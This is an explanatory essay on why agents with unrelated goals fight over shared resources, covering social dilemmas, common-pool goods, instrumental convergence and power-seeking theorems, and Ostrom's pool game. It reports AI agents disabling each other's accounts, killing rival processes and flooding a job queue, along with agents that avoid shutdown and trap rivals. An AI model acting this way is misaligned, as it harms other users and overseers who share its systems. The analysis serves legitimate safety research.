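# Which Properties of an Environment Make Agents with Unrelated Goals Fight over Resources

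## Goals, resources and conflict: the basic ideas

Agents with unrelated goals can still come into conflict because they may need the same resources. For example, two programs might share a server, one predicting how proteins fold and the other rendering the frames of an animated film. Neither program's goal concerns the other's work, but both need the same processors, and an hour of processor time used for a protein can't be used for a frame. Whether they come into conflict depends a good deal on how many processors the server has, whether an administrator has set quotas, whether one program has permission to shut down the other's processes, and whether an interrupted job can resume where it stopped.

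A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Processor time is only a means for both programs. Two agents' final goals are unrelated when an observer who knows one goal can infer nothing about the other, and neither agent cares how the other fares.

Any conflict over the server would be over means, and a second server would end it. In a conflict over ends, the goals themselves are incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which experimenters told three copies of the same AI model to rewrite one shared piece of Python server software, each in a different language. The agents disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that killed competing processes on a loop. More hardware would not have helped, because whichever language the software ended up in, two agents would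 have failed. A rough test for distinguishing the two kinds of conflict is to imagine a second copy of the disputed thing, even if nobody could supply one, and ask whether the dispute would continue.

### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. Formal work usually represents an agent's goal with a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, which is higher the better things go by that goal. The rendering program, for example, might receive one point per finished frame. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each possible action, from what it can observe.

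A Markov game models several such agents acting in one environment. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions open to each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function per agent. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the agents' current actions. On the server, a state would record which process occupies which processor and how much of each job is done. The actions would include starting a process, asking for more processors, and killing another agent's process if permissions allow it.

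Nothing in this set-up ties one agent's reward to another's. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give each agent in their model its own utility function and use a separate function to measure how well the whole system is doing. This lets them describe cases where every agent acts sensibly by its own function but the system does badly.

Rewards come at different times, so an agent needs some way to weigh later against sooner. The usual device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent tries to make this sum as large as it can:

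r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now; with γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. This matters for conflict because an attack usually lowers the attacker's reward at first and raises it only later, if at all. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns its policy by trial and error from its own reward.

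### Greed and fear

Suppose each of two agents can either cooperate or defect. On the server, let cooperating mean staying within half of the processors, and defecting mean killing the other program's processes to get the rest as well. Four payoffs then describe the situation from one agent's side. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the punishment when both defect. T is the temptation, what an agent gets by defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff, what it gets by cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the standard conditions under which such a situation is a social dilemma:

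- R > P: both cooperating beats both defecting.
- R > S: both cooperating beats being the one who loses out to a defector.
- 2R > T + S: both cooperating beats an even chance of exploiting or suffering exploitation.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1. The first number in each cell below is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

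| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are units of an agent's own work finished overnight. Greed is the incentive to attack a program that keeps to its half of the machine, since killing its processes raises the agent's output from 3 to 4. Fear is the incentive to attack a program that is going to attack anyway, which raises output from 0 to 1 because each program then gets at least some time alone on the machine. Defecting yields one more unit whatever the other does, so two agents that consider only their own output both defect and finish 1 unit each, when they could have finished 3. If they took turns exploiting each other, they would alternate between 4 and 0 and average 2, which is still less than 3.

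Greed and fear can also occur separately. In the game called Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), an agent gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour but does worst when both attack, so there is greed without fear. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has fear without greed. An agent gains nothing by attacking a peaceful neighbour but may attack anyway because it cannot be sure that the neighbour is peaceful, so removing the profit from aggression does not always prevent it.

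These conditions compare an agent's payoffs only with that same agent's other payoffs, so nobody has to weigh proteins against frames. A social dilemma can therefore arise between agents with unrelated goals, provided that each one's results depend on what the other does. The features of an environment act by changing the same four payoffs. If attacks use more resources, T and P fall. If nobody can undo a successful attack, T rises because the attacker keeps its gains for longer, and S falls because the victim stays without what it lost.

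A two-by-two matrix treats cooperation as a single move, but real cooperation and defection stretch over time, come in degrees, and depend on partial information about what the other side has begun to do. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma, in which whole policies count as cooperating or defecting. They pick a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, one above the upper threshold counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither. They then have policies of both kinds play each other in the Markov game and enter the average long-run payoffs in a matrix like the one above. If the matrix meets the conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

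### Four kinds of goods

The payoffs depend on the kind of resource the agents want. Economists came to sort goods by two properties, rivalry and excludability, as Cole and McGinnis recount in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*. Paul Samuelson separated private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added clubs in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. Rivalry, which the Ostroms called subtractability, means that what one agent uses is no longer available to others. Excludability is how easily an agent can keep others from using the resource.

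| | High rivalry in use | Low rivalry in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Low excludability** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast |
| **High excludability** | Private good: food | Toll good, or club good: a theatre |

When one boat catches a fish, no other boat can catch it, but any boat can fish for those still in the water. Another person can listen to a forecast without leaving less for the rest, and it is hard to keep anyone from hearing it. A theatre can admit another spectator with little loss to the others until the seats run out, and its ticket desk keeps out people who have not paid.

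In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) lists mainframe computers as common-pool resources, alongside groundwater basins and forests, and identifies processing units as what users draw from a mainframe. The server is also a common-pool resource as long as either program can take any free processor. If an administrator reserves half of the processors for each program, the server works more like two private goods.

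*The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) makes the general point that both properties are matters of degree and depend on the technology and institutions of the moment. This is in slight tension with the distinction Cole and McGinnis stress in Elinor Ostrom's work between a resource and the rules for managing it. The two ideas can be reconciled if excludability means how difficult it is to keep others out at a given time, with the tools and rules then in force. A quota already in place when the programs start is then part of their environment, while one they negotiate between themselves is part of their behaviour and needs explaining too.

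Rivalry in use does not cause conflict by itself. If the server has 64 processors and neither program can use more than 20, every processor is still a rival good, but there are enough for both programs. Scarcity is a further property, which a resource has when there is less of it than all the agents together could use.

### Over-use, racing and attack

When a resource is both rival and scarce, several different problems can arise, and people often use one term for all of them, such as "competition" or "the tragedy of the commons".

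Over-use means that the agents together take more than the resource can support. This can happen even if no agent intends to harm the others, because each gets the whole benefit of what it takes and bears only part of the harm. Ostrom points out that the harm comes in two forms. Users may cause congestion, getting in each other's way for a time, or they may destroy the stock that produces the resource, as when a fleet catches so many fish that too few remain to breed. Processor time is subject only to congestion, because a program can't use up future hours in advance.

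An agent races when it takes a resource sooner or faster than it otherwise would, because others will take whatever it leaves. In Ostrom's example, several owners of oil wells may pump in an "uncoordinated race" that raises the cost of extraction and reduces the total amount of oil they can extract. Anthropic observed something close to this in a test where AI agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. The racing congested the queue, but it didn't require any agent to act directly on another.

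An attack is aimed at the rival. Killing another program's process, for example, yields no processor time directly, and the attacker benefits only from the rival's absence. In several of the learning experiments, agents attack by tagging, which means hitting another agent with a beam that removes it from the game for a set time. A successful attack may end in capture, where one agent controls the resource and others lose access to it. Captures differ in reversibility, meaning how easily and how soon the loser, a third party or the passage of time can undo them.

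In the sense that fits the server case, conflict is behaviour in which agents spend effort to reduce each other's access to something. This includes attacks but not simple over-use. Racing is a less clear case, and some races also involve conflict. Huang and colleagues studied agents that shared a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to reorder the queue. Paying speeds up an agent's own job and delays everyone behind it, so it is partly a race and partly a way to shut others out. Agents that paid repeatedly could hold on to the cheap tier and leave others with slower service or unfinished jobs.

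*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word more broadly. It counts as conflict any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. An outcome is off the frontier if some alternative would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers wasteful outcomes such as a congested queue or an emptied fishery, as well as fights. But it leaves out an attack that succeeds quickly and uses few resources. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the outcome in which one agent gets 4 and the other 0 is on the frontier, because the victim could do better only at the attacker's expense.

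Over-use and attacks can move in opposite directions. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which agents collected apples. The apples lasted longer once the agents had learned to tag one another, because fewer of them were harvesting at any time. A change that protects a resource may therefore not reduce fighting among its users, and vice versa.

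### What the learning experiments can show

Much of the evidence on which features of an environment matter comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, because experimenters can change one feature and hold the others fixed. In most of these experiments, however, every agent wants the same thing for itself, usually apples. In Gathering, the main game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent earns one point for each apple it collects and nothing for tagging, so the agents learn any aggression as a means of getting apples. The agents of Perolat and colleagues also collect apples for themselves. Such agents meet only half of the definition of unrelated goals. None of them cares how the others fare, but anyone who knows what one agent wants knows what all of them want, so these experiments show conflict only between self-interested agents with the same kind of final goal.

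Once two agents are after the same resource, it probably matters little whether they want it for the same purpose. Each learner in Gathering treats the other as part of the environment and adjusts its policy only to its own reward. If the rival wanted apples as fuel for rendering a film, but took them at the same pace and fought in the same way, the other agent would have the same experiences and should learn the same policy.

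How often agents compete for the same resources depends heavily on whether their goals are identical or different. When agents all want the same thing, their wants overlap completely by design. Agents with different final goals may need different things, stop once they have enough, or trade what they value less for what they value more. A game with a single good that is worth the same to everyone leaves no room for such trades. Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages does not show how often unrelated goals lead to conflict, because its agents' goals were incompatible as well as different. The amount of fighting in an apple game is therefore poor evidence of how often a film renderer and a protein folder would clash. Whether fighting rises or falls as apples become scarcer, or as attackers must give up more to attack, is more likely to carry over to those agents.

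## Why agents with unrelated goals can want the same resources

The film renderer and the protein folder both need processors because processors are useful for almost any computation. Money, energy, space and time are useful in the same general way. One argument for expecting conflict is that agents will try to get these few resources whatever their final goals are, because the resources help with so many goals. The resources are limited, so on this argument even agents with unrelated goals will each do better when the others have less.

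In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to preserve themselves, keep their present goals and amass resources. Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 into a thesis called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent has only as a means to another goal. It is convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations.

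Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. Hardly anyone disputes that money helps with most goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) points out that this does not settle whether agents will pursue whatever helps them. Thorstad could use money for many things, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The last step, that each agent does better when the others have less, depends on the environment and fails wherever there is enough for everyone. Several formal models make parts of the argument precise, but none covers all of it.

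### A universe of separate regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a single agent in a universe that consists of n regions. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that widens the agent's choice of actions, so technology counts as well as energy or matter. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

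U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same number whatever state the region is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether an agent will leave such a region alone, and their answer turns on what they call a cheap lunch. This is a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent invests and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are their example, since they cost energy to make and later return more than they cost. The model leads to three theorems:

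- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Suppose also that the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Suppose instead that the agent does care about the region. Every optimal plan still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

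The Bit Universe is a toy example of this. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Changing a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives each region a weight.

In a simple example, an agent starts with no energy and has access to two regions of four bits. Its home region reads 0000 and the neighbouring region reads 1111. Each 1 in the home region adds 1 to the agent's utility, and each 1 in the neighbouring region adds nothing. Using only its home region, the agent can burn two bits for energy and use that energy to change the other two to 1, for a utility of 2. If it burns the four neighbouring bits instead, it can change all four home bits to 1 and reach a utility of 4, so it burns them. If each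 1 in the neighbouring region adds w to the agent's utility, leaving that region alone gives 2 + 4w and burning it gives 4. The agent therefore burns the region if w is below one half and leaves it alone if w is above one half.

Even when the agent gives the region a high weight, the region is safe only because it is already in the state the agent likes best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that any region with a positive weight ends up with at most one 0, because the agent either burns the other 0s or changes them to 1s. Anyone who lived there and preferred a different pattern would lose that pattern, whether or not the agent cared about the region.

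The result for regions of weight 0 requires the other regions to contain at least as many 0s as the stripped region has bits. This is a form of scarcity, because the agent must have more uses for energy than its own regions can supply. An agent that has already turned every bit it cares about into a 1 has no reason to burn anyone else's. The theorems therefore assume that resources are limited relative to the agent's wants.

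### When trade beats taking

Some of Omohundro's critics replied that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, and others that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave everyone else alone. In the regional model, the agent can choose to trade with a region's occupants, and an agent indifferent to the region picks whichever action gains it the most resources on net. It therefore trades as long as trade yields a larger net gain than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect trade to yield more only while the agent is not much more powerful than all the occupants together.

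Abundant resources elsewhere protect the occupants less than one might expect. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt still gains by collecting it on Earth, where each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules a day. The occupants are protected if the agent would lose more than it gained by taking their resources, or would gain more by trading with them. An agent with no further use for energy would also leave them alone, but the model does not include agents that leave them alone only because they are too busy.

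The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether a cheap lunch exists, which the model takes as given. On the shared server, that would depend on permissions, how often an attempt to kill a process succeeds, and how many resources the attempt uses. The occupants of a region also never act in the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it covers other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in those agents' regions. The model thus explains why one agent would take resources, but it does not describe a contest in which the other side defends itself, retaliates or tries to strip the first agent's home region in turn.

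### POWER, a measure of how useful a position is

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do without regions and resources. They ask how useful it is to be in a given state if nobody yet knows what the agent's goal will be. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one agent. For a reward function R, let V\*(s, γ) be the largest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can collect starting from state s with discount factor γ. The POWER of the state is then

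POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is an average over many reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, since it has no control over that. The factor in front converts a sum over time into something like an average per step, so the result stays finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A program that has shut down stays in one state forever, and its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. A program that can choose between two states and remain in either gets the better of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With n such states, all one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1). Each extra option raises POWER by less than the one before. The second adds 1/6 and the eleventh adds only 1/132, so an agent that already has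 ten options would not give up much for one more. The gains shrink this quickly because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If a few states had very high rewards and the rest had none, the gains would shrink more slowly.

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the distribution contained only goals that favour shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. To get a result that holds for any distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. For example, suppose a patient agent must choose between shutting down and entering a room with two states, and it can stay in either one. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. The 3 falls on shutdown in two of them and in the room in the other four, so most permutations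 favour the room.

The general theorems have the same form. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of the options available from another, the first state has the higher POWER under at least as many permutations as the second. Under some further conditions on the environment, moves that keep more options open are also optimal for at least as many permutations as moves that keep fewer. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward tends not to settle in any given state, so it tends to avoid a state it can never leave, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens one of these results for a small example environment with three places to stay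 besides shutdown, from at least half of permutations to at least three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues also show that POWER changes little across moves the agent can easily reverse. If an agent can move back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore has little reason to hurry to a position it can reach just as well later. Large differences in POWER arise where a choice closes off the alternatives.

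All of these theorems concern a single agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why this happens. An agent can gain options without leaving others with fewer, so testing whether it does leave them with fewer requires at least two agents.

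### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents and computed it in gridworlds, simple environments in which agents move from cell to cell. Agent H stands for a human. Agent A stands for a powerful AI that learns so much faster that, from its point of view, the human's behaviour is fixed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent. In the main case the two are statistically independent.
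2. Let H learn the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy, and let A learn the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. For every state, average the future reward that each agent collects, using the POWER formula.

In the last step, H still follows the policy it learned in the second. That policy is usually no longer the best one, because A has stopped moving at random. H's POWER therefore measures how well its old policy works now that A is pursuing a goal.

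A state here is a joint position, meaning one cell for H and one for A. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER values across all joint positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values rise and fall together perfectly, −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

The first experiment used a 3 × 3 grid. The agents could share a cell and pass through each other, so there were 81 joint positions. When both agents had the same reward function, the correlation was exactly 1. H had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner than when their positions were swapped, presumably because A was better placed to pursue their shared goal. With independent rewards, the correlation was about −0.5, and H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner.

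Harris and Suo also tried cases in between, giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, so that β is the correlation between their rewards. The POWER correlation stayed negative until β reached about 0.2. They call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other unless their goals have some positive overlap. They note that the 0.2 figure depends on this way of mixing the two cases, and a different method could give a different threshold.

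The larger experiments all used independent rewards and a maze with 31 open cells. In one version the agents could share a cell, which gave 961 joint positions. A second version banned sharing, which left 930 joint positions and allowed one agent to block the other's path. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER values.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
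|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking brought the interests of short-sighted agents slightly closer together, because it gave both a reason to avoid being next to each other. When A stood beside H in a corridor, H's POWER was 0.680 if they could share cells and 0.640 if they could not. A's POWER also fell when the two were adjacent. When A was at a junction elsewhere, blocking made almost no difference to H's POWER (0.653 against 0.651).

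For far-sighted agents, blocking had the opposite effect. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and A could trap H inside by standing at the exit. H's POWER was much lower in the two cells where this could happen, and A's POWER was highest when H was in one of them. The advantage of blocking appeared rather suddenly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

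### Why the correlation was negative

The agents on the 3 × 3 grid could not block each other, use anything up or keep each other out of any cell. They were still at odds over means because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every joint position, so a cell might be worth 0.9 to H when A stood in one corner and 0.1 when A stood in another. On the server, the equivalent would be making the film renderer's score depend at random on which processor the protein folder was using.

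Each agent's reward therefore depended on where the other one stood. Whenever A moved, it changed the rewards of all the cells H could reach. H had learned its policy against an A that moved at random, but now faced one that moved towards the joint positions it preferred. The more freedom A had to do this, the more POWER it had and the less effective H's old policy was. This probably explains much of the negative correlation.

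A small change to the set-up removes the effect entirely. Suppose each agent's reward depends only on the cell it occupies itself, and suppose the agents can share cells. Nothing A does can then affect where H goes or what H earns there. H's POWER depends only on its own cell h, so it can be written f(h), and A's depends only on its own cell a, so it can be written g(a). In a grid with n cells, every combination of h and a occurs exactly once among the n² joint positions. The average of f(h) × g(a) over all of them is

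(1/n²) Σₕ Σₐ f(h) g(a) = [(1/n) Σₕ f(h)] × [(1/n) Σₐ g(a)]

The right-hand side is the product of the averages of f and g. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so here it is zero. The correlation is also zero, provided that POWER varies from cell to cell. This holds for any maze and any discount factor. The order of training doesn't matter either, because H's policy remains optimal however A behaves.

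The −0.5 on the small grid is therefore weak evidence that agents with unrelated goals conflict over means. The agents' rewards were statistically independent, but both agents had preferences about their joint position and could seldom both have the one they liked best. Their situation was closer to Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages than to two programs on a shared server. A second grid would not have helped, since each agent would still have wanted the other to stand in particular places. The threshold of 0.2 has the same weakness, because if each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the agents would have started at neutrality without any overlap in goals.

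Comparing the table's two columns is more informative, because the rewards worked the same way in both and only the physical rule changed. The rule introduced rivalry in the use of each cell, and for far-sighted agents it changed the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. Even this result is hard to interpret, because A's own rewards depended on H's position, so A could gain from controlling where H was, aside from any benefit of keeping H out of its way.

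A cleaner test, which Harris and Suo do not report, would combine the rule against sharing with rewards that depend only on an agent's own cell. Excluding shared positions would by itself make the correlation slightly negative. If the agents never hindered each other, it would be −1/(n − 1) in a maze of n cells, or about −0.03 for 31 cells. A correlation well below that would have to come from the agents getting in each other's way, as the argument predicts.

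The training method also limits what we can conclude from the results. H could not adapt to A, whereas a learner that had been shut in the corridor once would probably stay out of it. A could exploit H's fixed policy so well that A's POWER hardly depended on H's position. The results therefore describe a fast learner facing an agent that has stopped learning, while both agents keep adjusting in the apple-gathering games of Leibo and colleagues. Harris and Suo report that early tests suggested the policy A followed during H's training also had a fairly strong effect on the results.

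A negative correlation between POWER values shows that the agents would rank positions differently, and so might have something to fight over. It does not show conflict in the sense of effort spent on reducing another agent's access. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few examples. For example, the blocked corridor shows that a far-sighted agent can gain from shutting in another agent whose goals are independent of its own, at least under their reward scheme.

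### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of the single-agent theorems, in the 2024 paper and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Thorstad's target is the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Some of the objections are weaker against the more modest claim that agents with unrelated goals will want the same resources. For example, Thorstad objects that nothing in the regional model explains why designers would give the human region a low weight, and that the agents in these models lack moral understanding or motivation. By definition, though, agents with unrelated goals do not care how others fare, so these objections mostly concern how common such agents will be rather than what they would do.

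In the bank example, an agent may be indifferent to the bank's owners and still refuse to break in, because it has other goals or follows certain rules. Most people want to be paid, few would rob someone for money, and hardly any want to rule the world, so showing that a resource is useful does not show how far an agent would go to get more of it. Under uniform rewards, extra options also add less and less value, so an agent with many options may prefer to have one more and still not think it worth a fight.

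Thorstad's most effective objection to Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment called the Dreamland Problem. It starts with an environment in which the agent can shut down or carry on, and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each of these states, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of all the options outside, so the theorem implies that most permutations of the rewards favour going in. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers could neutralise a power-seeking agent by offering it Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and the fact that shutdown is only one state does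 not show that agents will avoid it.

This objection seems right as a criticism of counting. How many states an environment has depends partly on how someone describes it, and a count over permutations treats a goal that distinguishes between two ways of counting sheep as no stranger than a goal about films. The objection is weaker against the everyday version of instrumental convergence. Processors help with most computations because of what processors do, which doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides up the states.

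Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on permutations of them. If its rewards favour shutting down, it will shut down, however many permutations would have favoured carrying on. The count can be used to predict behaviour only if the process that produces agents could easily have given them the permuted rewards instead. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some permutations are likelier than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli later speculated that changing the reward settings in training would give agents different internal goals, which would make the count more relevant to real systems. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

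Keeping options open may not mean taking them from others. Thorstad cites work by J. Dmitri Gallow, who likewise finds that agents with unknown goals tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering other agents may close options off, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For example, a program that destroys its neighbour gains some processors but can no longer buy anything from it.

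Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partially defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending them in every direction, to the extent that they improve an agent's chances whatever its goal. The Dreamland Problem does not threaten these two results, because the sheep-counting network contains only a relabelled copy of the outside world's options.

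Real choices are rarely that simple, because most actions close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. A second path lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that would be content with any outcome except one prefers the first path, where its chance of success is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Nobody can say which path gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

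According to Tarsney, instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may predict rather little in a world of many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things of value. Two programs with limited permissions on a shared server are much closer to the second situation.

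Tarsney leaves open when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. In the example given, people ordering a pizza together all like the same toppings, and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested. Each can therefore get the group to order any possible pizza, so they all have absolute power at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person could be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others lacked the power to prevent it. On a server, even programs that never defer can both gain power while there are idle processors for new jobs. Once every processor is busy, the renderer must either wait for a job to finish or take a processor from the protein folder before it can start another job.

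## Rivalry in use: when one agent's gain leaves less for others

Processor time on a busy server is rival in use, but resources differ in how rival they are. The degree of rivalry is how much less the other agents can get when one agent takes one more unit of a resource and the others keep trying to get as much as before.

One agent's use of a mathematical proof takes nothing from others, because any number of agents can use the same theorem. A road is an intermediate case. An extra car delays nobody at night, but in rush hour it slightly delays every driver behind it. An apple is fully rival, since once one agent eats it, there is one apple fewer for everyone else. Catching a fish can leave others with a loss of more than one fish, because the fish might have bred if it had stayed in the water.

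### Stock and flow

To calculate that extra cost, we need to distinguish a stock from a flow. A stock is how much of a resource exists at a given moment, such as the number of fish in a lake. A flow is how much enters or leaves in a given period, such as the monthly catch. Ostrom similarly distinguishes a resource system, such as the lake, from the resource units that people take from it. The rivalry is over the units, since many boats can use one lake at once.

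Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever the boats leave at the end of the month doubles by the next, up to that limit. If they leave 40 tons, they find 80 the next month. If one boat takes an extra ton, they leave 39 and find 78, so one extra ton caught now means two fewer tons a month later. But if the boats would otherwise have left 60 tons, the extra ton makes no difference the next month, because 59 tons and 60 tons both grow back to 100. The boats can take up to 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but if they take more, they will find fewer fish the next month.

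Real stocks seldom have such a sharp limit. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, use a smoother rule that is standard in the economics of fisheries. If S is the stock, K the most the environment can hold and r a growth rate, then each round adds

r × S × (1 − S/K)

Growth is zero when the stock is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the stock is half of K. Under this rule, taking one unit leaves the stock about 1 + r(1 − 2S/K) units lower after the next round of growth. With r at 0.6, that is 1.3 units when the stock is a quarter full and 0.7 when it is three-quarters full. Rivalry in use therefore increases as a stock runs down, even with the same kind of fish and the same boats.

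### A game with eight players

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker studied rivalry in a laboratory game that leaves out growth altogether. In each round, eight players receive some tokens, 10 each in some versions and 25 in others. A player can put tokens into a private option, which pays 5 per token whatever anyone else does, or into a common pool. If the players put X tokens into the pool in total, it returns

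23X − 0.25X²

and they share this in proportion to the tokens each one put in. Every token in the pool therefore earns 23 − 0.25X. The rivalry is in the second term, because each token that anyone adds lowers the return on all the others by a quarter of a unit.

The group's gain from using the pool is the pool's return minus the 5 per token that the players could have had from the private option, or 18X − 0.25X². That gain is largest when 18 − 0.5X = 0, which gives X = 36 and a gain of 324.

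Now take a single player who cares only about their own earnings. If the player puts in x tokens and the other seven put in Y between them, the player gains

x × (18 − 0.25(x + Y))

which is largest when x = (72 − Y)/2. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is choosing the best response to what the others do, so nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. If all eight choose the same x, then Y = 7x, and solving the equation gives x = 8. The pool receives 64 tokens instead of 36, and the group's gain falls to 128. That is 39.5 per cent of what was possible.

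The reason is that most of the loss caused by an extra token falls on the other players. In the best outcome, each player puts in 4.5 tokens on average. If one player then adds another, the new token earns 13.75 but lowers the return on that player's other tokens by about 1.1 in total. The player gains about 12.6, compared with 5 from the private option. The other seven players lose about 7.9 between them, so the pool's total return rises by only 4.75, and the group would have done better with the token in the private option.

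Greed and fear both give players a reason to put in more tokens. When everyone puts in 4.5 tokens, each player gains 40.5. A player with enough tokens who put in 20 while the others stayed at 4.5 would gain 102.5. If the others put in 8, a player who puts in 4.5 gains only 12.9, instead of the 16 they would gain by also putting in 8.

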